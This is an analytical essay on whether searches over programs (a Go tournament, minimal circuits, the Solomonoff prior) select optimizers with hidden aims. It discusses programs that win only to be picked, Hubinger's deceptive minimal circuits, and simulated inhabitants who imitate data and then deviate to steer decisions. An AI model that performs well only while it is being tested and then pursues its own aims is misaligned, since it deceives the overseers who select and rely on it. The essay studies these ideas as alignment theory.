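A small example shows whether a program should play to survive. In one position, moves a and b win and move c loses. A search picks one of the surviving programs, and a screen displays a message if that program plays b. Otherwise, the screen stays blank. If our program plays a or b, it survives along with nine others, three of which play b. It can't tell which survivor the search will pick, so it gives each the same chance.

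| Our program's move | Survivors | Survivors that play b | Chance of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| b | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| c | 9 | 3 | 33% |

A program that ranks the message above a blank screen returns b, and one with the opposite ranking returns a. Both play perfectly although neither values winning, so the test can't distinguish them from a program whose only aim is to win at Go.

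Playing c is never the worst option in the table. When our program loses, the search picks one of the other nine programs, and a third of these display the message. If b were not available and a were the only winning move, a program that ranks the message higher would do better by losing, because the chance of the message appearing would be 33% instead of 30%. So a program with preferences about the outside plays to survive only if its own winning moves can do more for those preferences than its replacement would.

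This condition is easier to meet in the full tournament. A program that loses one match from a won position drops out and gives up its influence in all the other positions. If it has a good use for its moves in some of them, it has a reason to win everywhere. But that reason disappears if its replacement is just as good. If all nine others played b, then b and c would both make the message certain.

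### Counting is different from preferring

The consequence-counting program ranks moves by how many statements it can prove from them, not by their outcomes, which weakens the commenter's argument. Suppose our program can now use the fact that the search will pick it if it survives, and will otherwise pick a program X. Suppose also that S proves 20 statements about the outside if the screen stays blank, and 50 if the message appears, because people then react to it. Move a scores 20 and move b scores 50. The score of c depends on X. If X leaves the screen blank, c scores 20 and our program plays b. But if X would display a longer message, from which S proves 60 statements, c scores 60 and our program chooses c, the losing move.

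Being deleted has consequences too, because another program then gets the job and has its own effects. Most consequences of our program's move may run through the outside world, but this is as true of losing moves as of winning ones, so it doesn't follow that the program plays to win.

A count favours survival only if the program compares whole policies, so that each assumption covers all of the program's moves. To prove anything about what happens after c, the program must first prove what X does, which uses up part of the allowed proof length. If X is complicated, few consequences of c fit within the limit. But if the program compares single moves, the same difficulty arises after a and b, because the assumption "C returns b in this position" doesn't determine what C does in the next one, and C may be as complicated as X.

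The number of provable consequences also has little to do with how much happens. If a computer gets stuck in a loop, a short proof by induction gives its state at every later step, which yields a huge number of provable statements. Proving a fact about people who wake up and argue over a message may take a long simulation. The consequence-counting program might choose the experiment that never ends over the message because an endless loop is easier to describe. A different proof system or length limit could reverse this choice.

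The commenter offers counting only as one example of what a program might do with consequences, so the argument doesn't depend on it. A program that assigns values to outcomes fits the argument better, but it must contain some ranking of outcomes, which the counting rule seemed to make unnecessary.

### Explosion and the chicken rule

Both kinds of program assume outputs that they don't give, so spurious proofs might mislead them. Explosion gives the counting program some protection. Suppose S has a short proof that C doesn't return b. The assumption "C returns b" then leads to a contradiction, from which S can prove anything, including that each cell contains both 1 and 0 at each step. That is twice as many statements as any consistent assumption could yield, so b gets the highest count and the program returns b. But then S has proved something false, so if S is sound, there is no such proof.

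A short proof that C returns a is also impossible, because it would rule out b and c and so give both the highest count. The chicken rule prevents such proofs in much the same way.

The protection is weaker than the chicken rule when the refutation is long. Suppose S needs most of the allowed proof length to show that C doesn't return b. The remaining symbols may cover statements about only 1,000 cells, so b gets 2,000 statements by explosion. If a has ordinary consequences for 5,000 cells and b has few other consequences, the program returns a. The theorem that C doesn't return b is then true, so it doesn't make S unsound. Under the chicken rule, the agent would have returned b as soon as it found the refutation, regardless of the counts.

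Even then, the mistake in the five-and-ten problem, where the agent took the $5 because a spurious proof made the $10 look worthless, doesn't recur. In a count, extra statements can only raise a move's score, so refuting a move never makes it look worse. A program that ranks outcomes gets similar protection if it takes the move with the highest provable value, as Slepnev's 2010 agent does.

### Winning from every position

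A program's move in one position has an effect outside the program only if the program also wins from all the other won positions. Otherwise, it is not selected, whatever it does in this position. A program that considers one position at a time therefore needs to know something about its own moves elsewhere. Its move depends on how it handles this requirement, as with DupocBot and CupodBot.

Suppose a contestant plays a winning move if it finds a proof that it plays winning moves in all other won positions, and otherwise plays a careless move that may lose. Let W be the statement "this program plays a winning move in every won position".

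1. Suppose W is provable.
2. In each won position, the program finds a proof that it plays winning moves in all the others. So it plays a winning move there as well.
3. Therefore, if W is provable, then W. S can prove this from the program's text.
4. By Löb's theorem, S proves W, and the program wins from every won position.

If proof lengths are limited, the argument needs Critch's version of the theorem and a high enough limit. The proof doesn't have to go through 10^172 positions one by one, because the program follows the same rule in all of them.

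A second contestant, with the mirror-image rule, plays a winning move unless it finds a proof that it loses from some other won position, in which case it makes a careless move. If its careless moves lose wherever a losing move exists, and there are at least two such positions, the same argument shows that it loses from all of them. If S proves that it does, the program finds the proof in each position, makes a careless move and loses. By Löb's theorem, S does prove this. The second contestant drops out even though its rule seems to favor winning more strongly, allowing a careless move only after a proof that winning is pointless.

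Comparing whole policies avoids this dependence on the form of the rule. A policy that wins from every won position leads to survival, and the program can determine this without first proving what it will do elsewhere.

### Can a contestant predict the pick?

The commenter's argument applies to a program that predicts its own selection. This prediction has two parts that differ greatly in difficulty. Predicting survival is fairly easy. A program that plays a winning move in every won position will win from any such position against any opponent, so it needs no information about the other contestants. It only has to compute which moves win and stay within the cycle limit.

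To predict whether the search will pick it, the program may need to work out which of the others survive. It can't do this by running the whole tournament. Each move is limited to 2^2^2^2^2^100 cycles, and many contestants use almost that many on a single move, so the tournament takes far more cycles than a contestant has for one move. A contestant that ran the tournament would also have to run a copy of itself, which would run the tournament again, so it would never finish.

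Still, T is so large that the number of contestants is negligible beside it. A contestant could therefore run each of the others on every position for up to √T cycles and compare their moves with those of a minimax program, using only a tiny part of its allowance. It would then know how every contestant that never needs more than √T cycles will fare. Contestants that take between √T and T cycles are harder to predict. They include any program that searches for proofs for almost as long as the rules allow, and the consequence-counting program may well be such a program.

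For difficult cases, a contestant needs a proof that is shorter than the run. The number of these proofs it needs depends on how the searchers choose among the survivors. Suppose they put all contestants in a fixed pseudorandom order and take the first survivor. A contestant then has to show only that each one ahead of it makes at least one mistake, which is enough to fail, so the first contestant in the order has nothing to show.

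Suppose instead that the searchers number the survivors from 0, divide a fixed number by the number of survivors, and pick the survivor whose number is the remainder. If the fixed number is 27 and there are ten survivors, they pick survivor 7. To predict the pick, a contestant now has to know exactly how many others survive, so a single doubtful case makes the prediction unreliable. This method also gives influence to programs that the searchers don't pick. If survivor 2 had lost a match on purpose, there would have been nine survivors, the remainder would have been 0, and survivor 0 would have been picked. Survivor 2 can therefore change which program is picked by choosing to win or lose, even though its choice between a and b has no effect.

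A contestant that can't prove who gets picked may be unable to prove any conditional about the message. A purely proof-based program then falls back on a default move. A program that uses probabilities can still reason about the message, as the table with ten survivors shows, because it only needs to know that it has some chance of being picked. In "agent simulates predictor", the agent lost money because it could work out the prediction. Here, the program is weaker than the process it has to predict, and a rough estimate is enough.

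The program also has to work out how its moves would affect the world outside the game. The board position and the rules of Go don't contain this information, so the program has only its own text and whatever it can deduce. It would have to consider possible laws of physics, find a universe in which people run this tournament, and prove how they would react to the winner. It can't simulate that universe step by step, because the simulation would include the tournament. Instead, it would have to skip that period by proving that the computers keep working until they return a result. Such a proof is conceivable if the laws are simple, but it might not fit within the limit.

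Such predictions would be infeasible with any realistic amount of computing power. In the discussion of *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, another participant objected to its training method because "insane things happen" with unlimited computing power. RogerDearnaley answered that the method doesn't have to work in that limit, because he expects to use it on research assistants of roughly human ability. For the same reason, the Go search is limited evidence about ordinary searches. A program in an ordinary search might still reason about its selection with less computation, without predicting the tournament.

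### Assuming selection instead of predicting it

The commenter mentions that the program can use less computation by assuming that the search would select it, because otherwise its choice doesn't matter. Similarly, a voter may consider only the case in which her vote breaks a tie, since her vote changes nothing in all other cases.

Between two winning moves, this is sound reasoning for a program with preferences. Let p be the probability that the search picks the program if it survives. Let V(a) and V(b) be the values of the outcomes if the search picks it and it plays a or b, and let K be the average value if the search picks another survivor. Then:

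- Playing a is worth p × V(a) + (1 − p) × K.
- Playing b is worth p × V(b) + (1 − p) × K.

The difference is p × (V(b) − V(a)). Its sign is the same for every p above zero, so the program can set p to 1 and still choose correctly. It doesn't need to know the other survivors, the order or the result of the pseudorandom calculation. It still needs to know V(a) and V(b), so it must still work out what the outside world is like.

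The search never picks a program that loses from a won position. If a program in such a position assumes "the search picks me", then adding "I play c", where c is a losing move, produces a contradiction, from which every statement follows. The counting program therefore gives c the highest count, and a program that takes the move with the highest provable value can prove any value for c. Both programs play c and are not picked, so the assumption that was supposed to direct them towards the effects of being picked makes them lose.

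The program can avoid this contradiction with a more careful assumption, "if I survive, the search picks me". Playing c then leads to deletion and a replacement, which the program can compare with what follows from a and b. This assumption is false for most survivors, since the search picks only one of them. With a complete record of the tournament, the program could refute the assumption and would again be able to prove anything. It avoids this problem because the record is far too long for it to find.

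Sometimes a much shorter refutation exists. Suppose the searchers check programs in a fixed order, and a twin of our program comes earlier. The twin's text has one extra space, and S proves that the two programs always make the same moves. If our program survives, so does the twin, and the search reaches the twin first. So S can quickly prove that the search never picks our program, whatever our program plays. Under the more careful assumption, every policy that leads to survival then produces a contradiction.

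The twin also makes the calculation with p and K incorrect, because K is no longer the same for a and b. If our program plays b, the twin does too, so the message appears even when the search picks the twin. Our program then has logical control over the message through the twin's selection. It should therefore assume that, if it survives, the search picks some program that provably makes the same moves, either itself or another. Its choice then matters whenever the search picks any of these programs, so p becomes the chance that the search picks one of them.

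## How common would such programs be among the survivors of a search?

The chance that the search picks a program or one of its twins doesn't affect how the program ranks two winning moves, but it matters to the people who will use the survivor. The commenter who described the Go search says consequence-counting programs are reasonably common among the contestants, but gives no calculation.

If such a program can play perfectly and fits in a gigabyte, the search includes a huge number of versions of it. A million-bit program leaves more than 8.5 billion bits of the gigabyte free, and each way of filling them gives a different contestant. The number of these contestants has 2.6 billion digits, but so does the number of all contestants, so their share of the total is more useful than their count.

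### Why short programs dominate

Suppose the contestants are all the strings of n bits, and their programming language is self-delimiting: the computer can determine from a program's text where it ends, and ignores whatever follows. If n is 5 and 101 is a complete program, four of the 32 strings begin with it (10100, 10101, 10110 and 10111), a share of 1/8, or 2^-3.

A program of k bits fixes the first k bits of an n-bit string and leaves n − k bits free. So 2^(n−k) of the 2^n strings begin with it, a share of 2^-k, which doesn't depend on n. No string begins with two different programs, because no complete program in such a language is the beginning of another.

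If two programs both survive, the search is more likely to pick the shorter one by these odds:

| Difference in length | Odds for the shorter program |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 to 1 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 to 1 |
| 100 bits | about 10^30 to 1 |
| 8,000 bits | about 10^2408 to 1 |

Twenty bits are only two and a half characters of ordinary text, and they already make the longer program a million times rarer.

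A kind of program can be much more common than any single program of that kind. Suppose a program has k bits that have to be right and 20 more that specify which outcomes it prefers, and every setting of those 20 bits gives some preference. There are then 2^20 programs of this kind, each with a share of 2^-(k+20), so their combined share is 2^-k and depends only on the bits that have to be right. This supports the commenter's argument, which only requires a program to have some ranking of outcomes. But it also raises the share of harmless programs, since a program that tries moves one by one can try them in any order.

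The odds also depend on the programming language, and a 20-bit advantage in one language could easily be a disadvantage in another. For example, a built-in command for searching through proofs would shorten consequence-counting programs, while one for legal Go moves would favour ordinary Go-playing programs.

The count also weakens the claim that contestants commonly contain an interpreter, and with it most of their own source code. The claim may be true of programs that use most of their gigabyte, but a typical survivor is a short program followed by nearly a gigabyte of text that it never reads. A 100-kilobyte interpreter takes up 819,200 bits, so including one makes a program shorter overall only if it shortens the rest of the code by more than that, which is impossible when the program is only a few kilobytes long.

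### The exhaustive solver

The obvious rival is the minimax program, which works out every possible continuation. Its central part is only a few lines long:

```
def won(p):
    if finished(p):
        return score(p) > 0
    return any(not won(q) for q in next_positions(p))
```

Here p records the board, the player to move and any history the rules require, and score(p) is that player's margin in a finished game. The program plays the first move that leaves the opponent without a winning position. The rest of the code implements the rules of Go, and the program needs no knowledge of strategy. It can finish because the time limit is enormous.

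Such a search depends little on the particular game, as an exchange about chess in the discussion of *The Best Way to Align an LLM* shows. One participant invented a variant in which rooks and bishops move at most four squares, and claimed that a computer could master it only by reinforcement learning. Another replied that one could edit the rules of a chess engine from before 2017, because its minimax search would still work. One would also have to guess new values for the two pieces, perhaps 3.5 points for a rook instead of 5. An exhaustive solver doesn't need piece values, because it never has to evaluate an unfinished game.

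A consequence-counting program needs more parts:

- a proof searcher, with axioms, rules of inference and a procedure for going through the proofs
- its own source code, which the quine trick supplies at little cost
- a definition of the statements it counts, and a way to compare policies
- a way to find the world in which people run it

Such a program might not need any knowledge of Go. The rules are part of the tournament, so a program that had found the right world could learn them there.

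The program needs instructions for recognising a world in which people run this tournament, and those instructions take up space. If it saved those bits by counting consequences in every possible world instead, it would have no reason to win. For every simple world in which move a has many more consequences than move b, there is another, about as simple, in which the roles of a and b are reversed. The tournament would be one world among all of these, with no special weight.

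Neither the commenter nor the other participants estimated the length of either program. The solver seems likely to be shorter, because both programs need a search and rules to search with, and the consequence-counting program also needs other parts. If the solver took 1,000 characters and the consequence-counting program 2,000, the search for programs would pick the solver with odds of about 10^2408 to 1. These lengths are invented, but a large difference in either direction would make the search almost certain to pick the shorter kind. For both kinds to be reasonably common, their lengths would have to agree to within a few bits, after allowing for the free choices in each.

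### Tasks that are harder to describe

The comparison could come out differently for a task whose goal takes many bits to describe. Suppose testers want a program that acts on their values, and describing those values takes 10,000 bits. A program could contain this description, or it could have an aim of its own that takes 10 bits to state and work out from its knowledge of the world that it will be picked if it acts on the testers' values during the test. If the instructions for this reasoning take fewer than 9,990 bits, the program with its own aim is shorter. The goal in Go is to win, which takes few bits to describe, so replacing it with another aim would shorten the program very little.

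*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) gives the general form of this argument. Many short programs are powerful optimizers, meaning they search for whatever best achieves some objective. For a sufficiently complex task, the shortest solution is probably one of them. Most objectives, especially simple ones, differ from what the people running the search want. An optimizer with such an objective may still do well in the test if it benefits from being selected, for example because it can act on its objective afterwards. Hubinger adds that the argument doesn't carry over straightforwardly to actual machine learning.

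The argument assumes that an optimizer with a simple aim is shorter than every program that does the task without such an aim. This is more plausible when the alternative is a complete list of human values than when it is a minimax search. A program could also contain a short instruction to find out what the testers want and do it, which might take no more space than an arbitrary aim plus the reasoning about selection.

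### The smallest circuit for a task

A search that favours short programs doesn't penalise long calculations. *Open question* (Christiano, 2018) asks whether penalising them would prevent "daemons", programs that pursue their own goals and predict well only because good predictors survive. Christiano was convinced that searching for simple predictors with unlimited computing power can produce daemons, but he suspected that a search that selected only for efficient computation wouldn't.

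To make the question precise, he asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates, such as "and", "or" and "not", without loops. Each gate runs once, so the number of gates measures both how long the circuit's description is and how much it computes.

Christiano's intuition was that the smallest circuit for a task couldn't contain a daemon. A daemon has to work out whether it should predict well, and during the test the answer is always yes. A circuit that skips this step and simply predicts well does the same job with fewer gates, and it can't later decide to predict badly. Similarly, a contestant that first decides whether to try to survive and then calculates a winning move does more work than one that only calculates the move.

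He also saw why this would be hard to prove. One way to prove it would be to find a method that removes the unnecessary part of any daemon, but no efficient method can do this if the daemon's parts are scrambled together, as in deliberately obscured code. One commenter pointed out that the method doesn't have to be efficient, because the claim is only that a smaller circuit exists.

Other commenters offered counterexamples. In one, the circuit has to predict what Christiano would answer after thinking for a given number of steps, up to some maximum. An accurate circuit simulates each step and reports his answer at the requested one. A smaller circuit always reports his answer at the last step. If Christiano has resolved never to use the extra steps to change an answer that could come up in training, the smaller circuit passes every test. On other questions, he could use the extra steps for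 his own purposes. The unwanted aims in this example come from the person the circuit imitates, so it doesn't show that an efficient search would produce such aims in other tasks.

Another commenter considered a program that finds a route for a travelling salesman by trying all the routes. A daemon that wanted the salesman to visit a certain city first could make the program try the routes that begin there first. This would affect the result only when several routes tied for best. It needn't make the program any longer, since the program has to try the routes in some order. Penalising extra computation therefore may not remove the kind of freedom that perfect Go players have between two winning moves. But the smallest circuit has no room to work out which order would serve an outside aim, so an order that served one would usually be there by luck.

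### Hubinger's construction

Hubinger argues that even the smallest circuit can behave deceptively, because it may contain a search of its own. His argument goes like this:

1. Take a large set of tasks such as "classify this image according to these training examples". Assume that the smallest circuit with a certain average score on the whole set first learns a policy for the task at hand, then runs it.
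2. Assume that for one of these tasks, the policy it learns is deceptive.
3. Combine all the tasks into a single task. It begins by choosing one of the original tasks at random, and nothing the circuit does can move it from one original task to another.
4. The average score on the combined task is the average over the original ones. So the smallest circuit that reaches the required score is the same as before.
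5. This circuit behaves deceptively in part of the combined task. So there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

This can happen because the quickest search for a policy may not find the policy that runs fastest. The outer search penalises every gate of the circuit, but the circuit's own search may favour simple policies, however long they take to run. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee" and compares it to the tiling problem for self-modifying agents. The circuit does search for a policy that solves the task, but nothing leads it to favour a safe one.

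A commenter noticed that steps 3 to 5 would work for any property, because they don't use the meaning of "deceptive" or the assumption that the circuit learns. If the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has the property on one of them, so does the smallest circuit for the combined task. The converse is trivial, because a single task is a set with one member. So the construction shows that two open questions are equivalent, and the whole argument depends on the two assumptions. Hubinger agreed that the proof is more general than his use of it, and said he included the details about learning to make the assumptions plausible.

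Another commenter doubted that learning is ever the fastest method. We train programs to recognise images because we don't know how to write one directly, but the smallest circuit needn't be one that anybody knows how to write. It could contain the finished policies and a quick test to decide which one to use. Hubinger replied that such a circuit becomes too large as the number of tasks grows. If each stored policy takes 1,000 gates and a general learner takes a billion, the learner is smaller once there are more than a million tasks. The commenter conceded that a plain table of policies would eventually be larger than a learner, but still expected good direct methods to beat learning.

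This disagreement is partly about the difference between a small circuit and a fast program. A program can store a huge table and quickly read one entry from it, but in a circuit every entry adds gates. Hubinger's assumption is therefore more plausible for circuits than for programs judged on speed alone.

In a later comment on *Open question*, one participant found the construction reasonably convincing but asked whether the problem comes from the search for small circuits or only from the learning inside the circuit. If it comes only from the learning, one could try to make the inner search penalise computation too. Discussion in the following years suggested that this might happen automatically in some kinds of training. If the training process also adjusts the inner learner and penalises total time, it puts pressure on the inner learner to find fast policies. It is unclear whether this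 pressure is strong enough.

### Tighter limits on time and size

In the Go search, lowering the size limit from a gigabyte to a megabyte wouldn't change the relative odds of short programs, since a share of 2^-k doesn't depend on the length of the strings. A limit above the length of the solver but below that of the shortest consequence-counting program would exclude every consequence-counting program, but someone would have to know both lengths to set it.

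A size limit rules out survivors that only store the answers. A robot with 20 on/off sensors and one on/off motor can face 2^20 situations, so there are 2^(2^20) ways to assign an action to each situation. At most about 2^24,000 different circuits have 1,000 gates, so circuits of that size can implement almost none of these assignments. The ones they can implement have some regularity that a circuit can use. Similarly, a table with a move for each of the 3^361 Go positions wouldn't fit into a gigabyte, so any survivor has to calculate its moves, and the generous time limit lets it do so by brute force.

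Limiting the time has a larger effect. At any speed that real computers could reach, the exhaustive solver would be too slow to survive, and so would a program that searches for proofs about an entire universe. The test might also leave no survivors. If one program has room to store the answer to one difficult position and another program the answer to a different one, but none has room for them all, each fails where another wins. The searchers would then have to settle for a program that wins often, and such programs would need to contain knowledge about Go.

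Complete tables of the best moves in chess endgames can take up petabytes, while a program that computes those moves takes up only kilobytes but runs more slowly. A search that penalised both length and running time would probably favour a mixture, with a few megabytes of tables for common endgames and a calculation for the rest.

One way to combine length and running time is to count each doubling of the running time as one extra bit of length. Suppose the position alone determines who wins, so a solver can work out each position once and store the result. There are about 2^572 positions, so the solver might need 2^600 steps, which adds 600 bits to its effective length. A program that goes through all proofs of up to m bits takes about 2^m steps, which adds m bits. To match the solver, a consequence-counting program of the same length would have to prove how people react to its moves in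 about 600 bits, or 75 characters, which seems hopeless. Even a mild penalty on time therefore heavily favours the solver in this example.

But reasoning about selection can be much simpler than that. A program that already knows a lot about the outside world might only need to check whether the test is over. Hubinger notes that this check takes time, so a program that does the task without it has an advantage. But his construction suggests the advantage may disappear when the survivor itself searches for other programs. Ordinary neural-network training gives even less assurance, because it usually fixes the network's size and running time in advance and doesn't reward a network for skipping unnecessary steps.

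### Whether the unlimited case matters

In the 2025 discussion, the participant who distrusted unlimited computing power gave two reasons. The first was that large amounts of randomness can follow simple laws, as the molecules of a gas do, and such laws could support the evolution of life. The second was that a large enough neural network could contain all sorts of things by chance, so it might be a threat even before any training, when its settings are still random.

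The counting rule makes the second reason look weak. In a random string of N bits, a given program of k bits appears at about N × 2^-k places. A network with a trillion settings of 16 bits each has about 2^44 bits, so a particular 44-bit program should appear in it about once. To expect a particular 1,000-bit program, we would need about 10^301 bits, and the network would still have to run the program as well as contain it.

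Training moves a network towards settings that score well, so it can reach programs that a random pick would practically never find. We therefore can't infer how often training produces a program from how rare that program is among all strings. RogerDearnaley's reply, that his method only has to work at about human ability, needs evidence about training at that scale.

Theorists have other reasons to study the unlimited case. In the discussion of *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020), one commenter said that people assume infinite computing power more because of which parts of a problem they can solve than because of which parts are hard. The Go search is useful in this way because its test has no errors and it has no shortage of time.

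Some researchers also disagree that the limit is dangerous for every kind of training. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that training a model purely to predict should produce a predictor rather than an agent, "even in the limit". The essay lowers the estimated risk of this kind of training going wrong from 5–10% to 1–5% because models have remained predictors as they have grown much larger, though it says this could still change.

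## Does the same argument apply to a predictor that weighs all programs?

The Go search picks one program. A predictor can instead keep every program that has matched the data so far and combine their predictions, giving shorter programs more weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed this in the 1960s as an ideal way to learn from data, and AIXI predicts in much the same way. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that some of these programs would contain reasoners who match the data so that their programs gain weight, and that these reasoners would control many of the most important predictions.

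### Solomonoff induction

Take a self-delimiting programming language and all the programs in it that need no input and print 0s and 1s, possibly forever. A program p with a length of |p| bits gets the weight 2^-|p|, which is also its share of the contestants in a search. The universal prior gives each string x the combined weight of the programs that print x first:

M(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p whose output begins with x

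Solomonoff induction is prediction with this prior. After the data x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)), where x1 stands for x followed by 1.

Suppose only two programs have any noticeable weight. A is 10 bits long and prints 010101… forever. B is 13 bits long, prints the same first 200 bits as A, and then prints only 1s. If the data match A for 200 bits, they match B too, so those 200 correct predictions leave the odds between the programs at 2^-10 to 2^-13, or 8 to 1. For the next bit, A prints 0 and B prints 1, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 8/9. If the bit is 1, the predictor rules out A and follows B.

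The method still limits how many mistakes the predictor can make. Suppose some program of k bits prints the true data. Then M(x) never falls below 2^-k, however much of the data x contains. Whenever the predictor gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, M(x) falls by at least half. The predictor therefore makes at most k such mistakes, even if the data go on forever.

No program can calculate M exactly. It would have to determine whether each program that has printed nothing for a while will ever print another bit, which is a form of the halting problem.

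### Shortest programs can be roundabout

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) reviews Christiano's argument and the objections to it. He begins with an imaginary version of Python in which every letter must be typed ten times, except inside quotation marks. The obvious program for printing "Hello, world!" takes 67 characters. But Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program. Typing exec the long way and quoting the ordinary program takes 66 characters. For a program with 1,000 letters, using exec reduces the length from about 10,000 characters to about 1,040. For nearly every output, the shortest program in this language would therefore consist of exec and a quoted piece of ordinary Python. If the designers had added the ten-letter rule to make programs safer, most of these shortest programs would bypass it.

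Suppose someone uses the universal prior to predict what a certain person will type next. A program could simulate the person and her room, or the Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning, and then read off the typing. Simulating the whole universe may well take the fewest bits, because its starting state could be much simpler than the present state of a room. A program could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and read off their results. If that universe is simple enough, this indirect program may be the shortest, just as exec was. But then the prediction depends on what those inhabitants choose to report.

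### Christiano's argument

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some very short programs simulate a whole universe. For example, the Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on or off depending on their neighbours, and its rules fit into a few bytes. The universal prior has no penalty for running time, so the simulation can continue until life appears.
2. Evolution is a simple process that probably happens in many such universes. Some of the creatures it produces have preferences, and over time they gain control of much of their universe.
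3. The program prints some part of what happens in its universe, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals. This is its output channel.
4. The inhabitants discover that their physics is simple. They conclude that whatever they write into a simple output channel has weight in the universal prior, and so can influence anyone who makes decisions with it.
5. They look for people in other universes who do this, work out what data those people have seen, and write the same data into the channel. Their program keeps its weight while most others drop out.
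6. When a prediction is about to settle a decision they care about, they write whatever leads to the decision they prefer.

Xu gives an example in which we are the inhabitants. One program in the universal prior simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. We could choose what it prints by moving iron. This program has very little weight because its instructions are long, so we would look for output channels that take fewer bits to describe. Inhabitants might want to influence which program the predictor's users run next, because they could then get the users to run one that shares the inhabitants' values, or even one that contains the inhabitants.

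A program that predicts well and then turns bad doesn't always need extra text to make it switch. Program B does need extra bits to tell it when to switch, but the programs in Christiano's argument contain only some laws of physics, a starting state and instructions for reading a channel. Their switch comes from the inhabitants' reasoning, which adds nothing to the program's length. In Christiano's smallest circuits, however, such reasoning requires extra gates.

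### The accounting in bits

The programs with inhabitants are dangerous only if they outweigh the intended program, which simulates our universe and reads the data from the right camera. Let D be the length of the intended program, including the bits needed to locate the camera in space and time.

The program needs bits to specify the inhabitants' universe and an output channel. It needs more if only some civilisations try to influence the prior, for example 10 bits if one in a thousand does. The total is w bits. The inhabitants' output then has to match our data rather than someone else's. They can write different data in many places, and extra bits in the program can select the place.

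Selecting our data would take D bits if the inhabitants imitated everything in the universal prior. But they have no interest in cameras that nobody uses for decisions. If a share f of the prior's weight is on data used in important decisions, ignoring everything else multiplies our data's share by 1/f, which saves s = log2(1/f) bits. The shortest program with inhabitants therefore has about w + D − s bits, and it outweighs the intended program if s is greater than w.

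Take invented figures of D = 1,000 and w = 90:

| Saving s | Intended program | Program with inhabitants | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,010 bits | 1,024 to 1 for the intended program |
| 100 bits | 1,000 bits | 990 bits | 1,024 to 1 for the inhabitants |

A difference of 20 bits in a rough estimate therefore decides who controls the prediction.

Xu estimates that the rules of the Game of Life take about 4 bytes in the most favourable language. He thinks 8 bytes could describe a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 bytes an output channel. His total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and he considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. Christiano expects describing a universe with inhabitants to take only a few tens of bits.

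On the other side, Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that gives the inhabitants' universe a high weight. The inhabitants save 20 to 30 bits by ignoring the others. If one decision in a thousand is important, they save another 10 bits. Christiano points out that a camera that guides decisions is no simpler to locate than any other place on Earth. If one place in a quadrillion matters this much, aiming at those places saves about 50 bits. Together, these savings come to less than 128 bits, but they cover only some of what the inhabitants can ignore.

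Xu also makes a more generous argument. He thinks that data showing someone using a particular version of the universal prior for an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information, so even 1,000 bytes to specify a universe is small by comparison. This seems to compare the wrong quantities. The saving can't exceed D, because all important data together weigh at least as much as our data alone. And the intended program for a megabyte of camera data need not be a megabyte long if a much shorter program simulates the universe that contains the camera.

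There is also a third kind of program, which looks for important data directly, without any inhabitants. It gets the same saving s and has no motive to deviate. A critic who debated the argument with Christiano at length gave these estimates, which he considered very uncertain:

| What the program needs | Bits |
|---|---|
| A civilisation appears | 18 |
| The program has printed nothing before then | 18 |
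| The inhabitants guess an output channel correctly | 40 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 |
| They decide to deviate later | 5 |
| **Total with inhabitants** | **96** |
| **A direct description of important data** | **30** |

On these figures, the harmless program is heavier by a factor of 2^66. Christiano disagreed mainly about the last line. A direct description has to define which predictions matter and which version of the prior people are using, and he expects this to take more bits than the simplest signal that a civilisation could deliberately produce. He also thought the estimate that only one civilisation in a million would try (the 15 and 5 bits) was surprisingly pessimistic, but not indefensible. The dispute is therefore about whether it takes fewer bits to describe importance or to describe a world whose inhabitants work out what is important, and nobody has a reliable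 way to measure either.

### Can the inhabitants find the output channel?

The inhabitants can't see what their program prints. A program that simulates their universe could read any part of it, and for each program that prints a cell's state as 1, there is another of the same length that prints it as 0. The critic concluded that the inhabitants have no idea how their actions affect the output, so they can't steer it.

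Christiano replied that the inhabitants don't have to know. They can pick one encoding, for example light of one frequency for 1 and another for 0. A program that reads the signal the wrong way round makes wrong predictions from the start and drops out. Only programs that read it correctly gain weight, and they then print what the inhabitants want. The uncertainty puts the inhabitants at a one-bit disadvantage. They can also use many channels at once, and most ways of reading their universe that are beyond their control would print useless data anyway.

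A related objection is that nobody can control the simplest channels. Reading a cell from the first moment is simple, but in the Game of Life nobody exists at that time to control the cell. In our own universe, most places are too far away for us ever to affect. The intended program has a similar problem, as Christiano notes. It has to specify when to start reading, because the camera didn't exist at the beginning of the universe either. A very large starting time can have a short description, such as "2^2^100". A program might also wait for a pattern that doesn't occur naturally and start printing when it appears.

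According to this reply, the two programs are of the same kind, but they still differ in complexity. The inhabitants can choose the simplest channel they control, whereas the camera is wherever its owner happened to put it. However, the inhabitants live long after their universe began, when far more is going on, so any given signal is harder to pick out.

Physics may also prevent them from changing a cell as quickly as a program reads it. They would then have to use a slower channel, which might need a longer description. They could still finish all their calculations before they begin to transmit.

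### Who uses a prior that nobody can compute?

In step 5, the inhabitants look for people who use the universal prior, but the search seems to find no one. People in a computable universe can't use the prior, because nobody there can compute M. If they live in a universe where some device more powerful than any program can compute M, the inhabitants can't simulate that universe.

People in a computable universe could use an approximation, but a practical one has to cut off programs that take too long to run. Programs that simulate an entire universe until it produces a civilisation are among the slowest. On this view, the inhabitants of those simulated universes have weight in the true prior, which they can't study, but little or none in the approximations available to them.

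Self-reference adds another difficulty. If the inhabitants simulate a predictor that runs their own universe, the inner copy of that universe is always slower than the original. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when the predictor reads their output, the inhabitants have already produced it.

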